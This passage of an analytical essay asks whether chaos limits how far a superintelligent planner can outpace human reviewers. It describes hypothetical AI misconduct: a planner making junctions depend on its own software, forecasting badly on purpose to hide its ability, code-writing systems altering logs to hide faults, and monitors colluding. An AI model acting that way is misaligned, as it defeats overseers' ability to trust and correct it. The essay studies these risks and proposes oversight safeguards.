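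A separate objection is that the crude form of the argument, in which chaos is common and planning needs prediction, seems to imply that nobody can plan very far. Yet people have built cities and travelled to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and the steady improvement of weather forecasts counts against that. Barak and Edelman avoid the crude form by claiming only that the advantage shrinks. But as a reader of the essay pointed out, they would have to rule out every area where long strategies work, because an AI system would need only one.

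### Growth that doesn't average out

Weather may also be a poor model for what long-term planners care about. It stays within bounds, so the effect of a small push becomes indistinguishable from ordinary variation. One critic replied that wealth and technology have no such bounds on any timescale that matters to a plan. If two cities start with equal economies and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first is 63% larger after fifty years. A planner who could add that extra percentage point would gain a lasting advantage without forecasting any particular year.

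Barak answered that a simple rule can capture the steady part of such a process, that the rest is mostly noise in the long run, and that complicated rules suffer more from noise than simple ones. This is a good answer about forecasting, but a planner also has to discover which actions change the trend. Keeping refuges for susceptible insects is a simple rule, for example, but someone had to work out the theory behind it. Once someone finds such a rule, a reviewer can understand it and rivals can copy it, so the discoverer's advantage may not last.

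### Why modelling people's reactions isn't enough

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict people. Capable planners might seem likely to keep their largest advantage there, because the difficulty is less chaos than the number of reactions to consider. The paper calls an AI system solipsistic if its developers trained it as though the world would not respond to it. In its opening example, three competing AI systems learn to make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and by the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't eat out.

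In the standard mathematics of machine learning, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after the system takes action a in state s. Developers treat P as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues point out that once other people and programs see the system's policy π and adapt, the probabilities become

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

This is the Lucas critique in different notation, with P_π in place of θ(λ). They add that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to adapt, and the faster the patterns disappear. They call this property self-undermining and expect it to be stronger in more capable systems. A planner's good record from early, small-scale use may therefore overstate how well it will forecast once thousands of organisations follow its advice.

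The obvious remedy is to model the reactions as well, and Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why it fails:

- No data can show what happens when a new system operates at large scale among people who know about it, because this has never happened.
- People who expect the system to predict them may change their behaviour in response to the prediction.
- The number of possible combinations of many people's, institutions' and programs' actions is too large to calculate.

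These reasons differ in how much they help a reviewer. The lack of data limits everyone equally until somebody runs a trial. Reactions to a prediction are an obstacle, but Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast can sometimes account for them and still come true. The number of combinations limits whoever has the least computing power, so it may widen the gap between planner and reviewer. The position paper argues from theory and known cases and doesn't measure the size of these effects.

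Its second objection would apply even if a planner could predict every reaction. Trivedi and colleagues argue that open societies need procedures that let people contest decisions, contribute information only they have and demand reasons. A planner may correctly forecast that the city's shopkeepers will accept a congestion charge, but the council would still need to ask them. If it doesn't, they may reject the charge for that reason alone.

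### What a hundredfold advantage buys

Part of the gap in forecasting can be calculated. Suppose the planner knows the present state of a chaotic system 100 times more precisely than the reviewer does. Since 2^6.6 is about 100, errors must double about 6.6 times before the planner's forecast is as bad as the reviewer's forecast was at the start. The planner therefore sees

6.6 × the doubling time

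further ahead. If errors double every day, that is about a week. If they double every ten years, it is 66 years.

Suppose also that the reviewer's starting error is 1% and that both can tolerate an error of 16%. The reviewer's error reaches this limit after 4 doublings, and the planner's after 10.6.

| Time for errors to double | Reviewer can see | Planner can see |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4 days | 11 days |
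| One month | 4 months | 11 months |
| One year | 4 years | 10.6 years |
| Ten years | 40 years | 106 years |

For a ten-year plan, the first two rows leave both planner and reviewer unable to forecast the tenth year in detail, while in the last row both can. Only in the third row can the planner do so when the reviewer can't. With these figures, the planner's better data give it an advantage in forecasting the tenth year only if errors double every 11 to 30 months. If the planner knew the present 10,000 times more precisely than the reviewer, that range would widen only a little, to between 7 and 30 months.

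In real systems, the planner's advantage can be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so a hundredfold improvement in precision would extend the forecast by less than a week. Other errors grow linearly. If the planner and the reviewer are both projecting a steady trend, such as the ageing of a population, and the planner knows its rate 100 times more precisely, the planner can forecast 100 times further ahead. The planner may also have a better model of how the system works, which the calculation leaves out. In human affairs, that could easily matter more than better measurements. Nobody has measured a reliable doubling time for a city or an economy, so the council can't yet tell which row of the table applies to its traffic.

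### Steering

A planner that can act repeatedly doesn't need to see far, so a short horizon limits it less than the table suggests. Suppose a disturbance to the city's traffic doubles every week until something stops it. If a committee meets every 13 weeks, the disturbance can grow about 8,000-fold between meetings. If a program corrects the signals every day, the disturbance can grow by only 10% between corrections. Both have the same predictability horizon, but only the program keeps the traffic close to its target. Speed and numbers therefore give an advantage that doesn't depend on foresight. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI system that imitated ten trillion capable people, each working at 100 times human speed, which would be far ahead of us without being omniscient.

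Good planners also choose plans that don't depend on forecasts. People handle the weather mostly by building roofs, drains and grain stores, which work whatever the weather does. Expert pinball players similarly avoid the chaotic part of the table. Another commenter suggested that a superhuman adviser would propose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

This reply weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, since it means that a short horizon won't stop a capable planner from achieving distant goals. But it also helps a reviewer, who can check a plan without forecasts if the plan doesn't depend on them. A council can check whether a drain is wide enough for the heaviest rain on record without knowing when the rain will fall. However, harmful plans can also work without forecasts. A planner that wanted lasting control of the city's traffic could propose at each step that one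 more junction depend on its own software, and this would work under almost any future.

### Knowing where the horizon lies

The planner may also know better than the reviewer which outcomes are predictable. If the centre's shops close in year six, the planner can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and the council may be unable to tell whether this is true. The planner can also mistakenly give a confident figure for something it can't predict.

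A confident figure is easier to test, because the council can reuse the planner's trial forecasts for other cities and find the lead time at which they stop beating the baseline. The test works only if the planner has not seen the outcomes, which is hard to guarantee if it learned from most of the internet. A planner could also forecast badly on purpose to conceal how far ahead it can predict.

To test a claim that something is unpredictable at a given lead time, the council can offer a reward to anyone, human or machine, who beats the baseline. One reliable success disproves the claim. If many independent forecasters try and fail, the claim becomes more believable, but a planner with better data or methods could still succeed.

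### Harm inside the horizon

Shared limits help least where the planner can predict consequences that the reviewer can't. Chess involves neither chance nor chaos, yet a grandmaster may be unable to explain why a program sacrificed its queen. A reviewer could have the same difficulty with a software update planned for next week.

The long reply to Barak and Edelman described how such harm could arise from short-term abilities alone. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it for how the code performs in its first hours. This selects for good code, but also for code that hides its faults, for instance by altering logs or discarding users' complaints. The company later discovers some of these tricks and trains the system not to repeat them. The system may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to avoid only the cheating that the company would eventually notice. In the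 second case its goals now depend on events weeks or months away, although nobody asked for long-term planning and its long-range judgement may be no better than a person's. The reply gave a "wild" guess of 40% that developers who kept using roughly current methods would face a significant problem of this kind.

Barak and Edelman argued that a system rewarded separately for each task has no reason to do worse on one task to do better on later ones, for example by planting a faulty test. MONA's training method relies on the same principle. But the company in the example loses this protection when it trains the system on problems discovered long after a task, because the reward then depends on long-term results.

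Edelman replied that the cover-up would have to be almost perfect, since some of the damage would show and companies would have their own reasons to act, as they do with a dishonest employee. Others in the discussion feared that companies would choose a quick fix that removed the visible symptoms. ARC, an AI alignment research group, describes a similar danger in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* If developers keep improving their measurements without solving the underlying problem, they may end up with AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically. A long run of good results would then be weak evidence that the next one will be good.

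Barak and Edelman expect people to use short-term AI systems to monitor other AI systems, for example by finding security holes before an attacker does. Their critic agrees that short, well-defined tasks will probably suit AI systems best, but worries that people would then depend on AI to restrain AI, and that monitors with the same faults as the systems they watch might join in the harm.

The planner could also try to influence the reviewers. AI Impacts reports that activity in parts of the brain is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of typically less than a second. Even a very accurate copy of a reviewer's brain would therefore soon stop matching the original, so the planner couldn't find the perfect argument by trying thousands on the copy. But swindlers succeed without simulating anyone's brain, because what usually persuades people stays predictable.

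### Plans that work without the distant forecast

The reviewer can make it a rule to approve only plans that are worth carrying out without any forecast from beyond the shared limit. The reviewer first asks the planner to list every forecast the plan relies on and its lead time. The reviewer then replaces each forecast beyond the limit with the whole range of outcomes that past records suggest, and checks whether the plan still looks worthwhile at the bad end of that range.

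Suppose, with invented figures, that the council trusts traffic forecasts for four years. A bus corridor that costs £18 million and saves travellers £6 million a year pays for itself in three years, so its case rests on forecasts the council can check. Widening the bridge costs £60 million, and the planner forecasts savings of £4 million a year, which would repay the cost in 15 years. Past records suggest the savings could be between £1 million and £6 million a year, so repayment could take 10 to 60 years, which is longer than the council trusts the forecasts. A movable barrier that gives the busier direction an extra lane costs £3 million, and would pay for itself in three years even if it saved only £1 million a year.

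The council should not rely on forecasts beyond its own horizon, even if they fall within the planner's, unless the planner has passed a test like the one on other cities' records. Like Barak and Edelman's AI adviser, the planner should also explain each step by its effect on something the council can measure. A strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies does not meet this requirement, however good it is.

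This rule catches plans that depend on distant forecasts, but not a planner that quietly makes every junction depend on its software. To guard against that, the council needs limits on the size of each step, and people or systems that look for hidden harm and have nothing to gain from the planner's success.

Barak and Edelman and their critics disagree mainly about how much a council loses by refusing strategies it can't follow. It loses almost nothing if simple rules do as well as any planner beyond the horizon, but if long, unexplainable strategies often work, it loses a good deal, and a rival city that trusts its planner blindly may pull ahead. Companies and armies would feel this pressure more than cities. Barak and Edelman suggest measuring how noise and unpredictability affect AI systems of different sizes. If the larger systems lost their lead over the smaller ones as the noise and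 lead time grew, that would suggest a council loses little by refusing such strategies. The evidence would come from simulated worlds, but it would be better than the test scores of Swedish executives.
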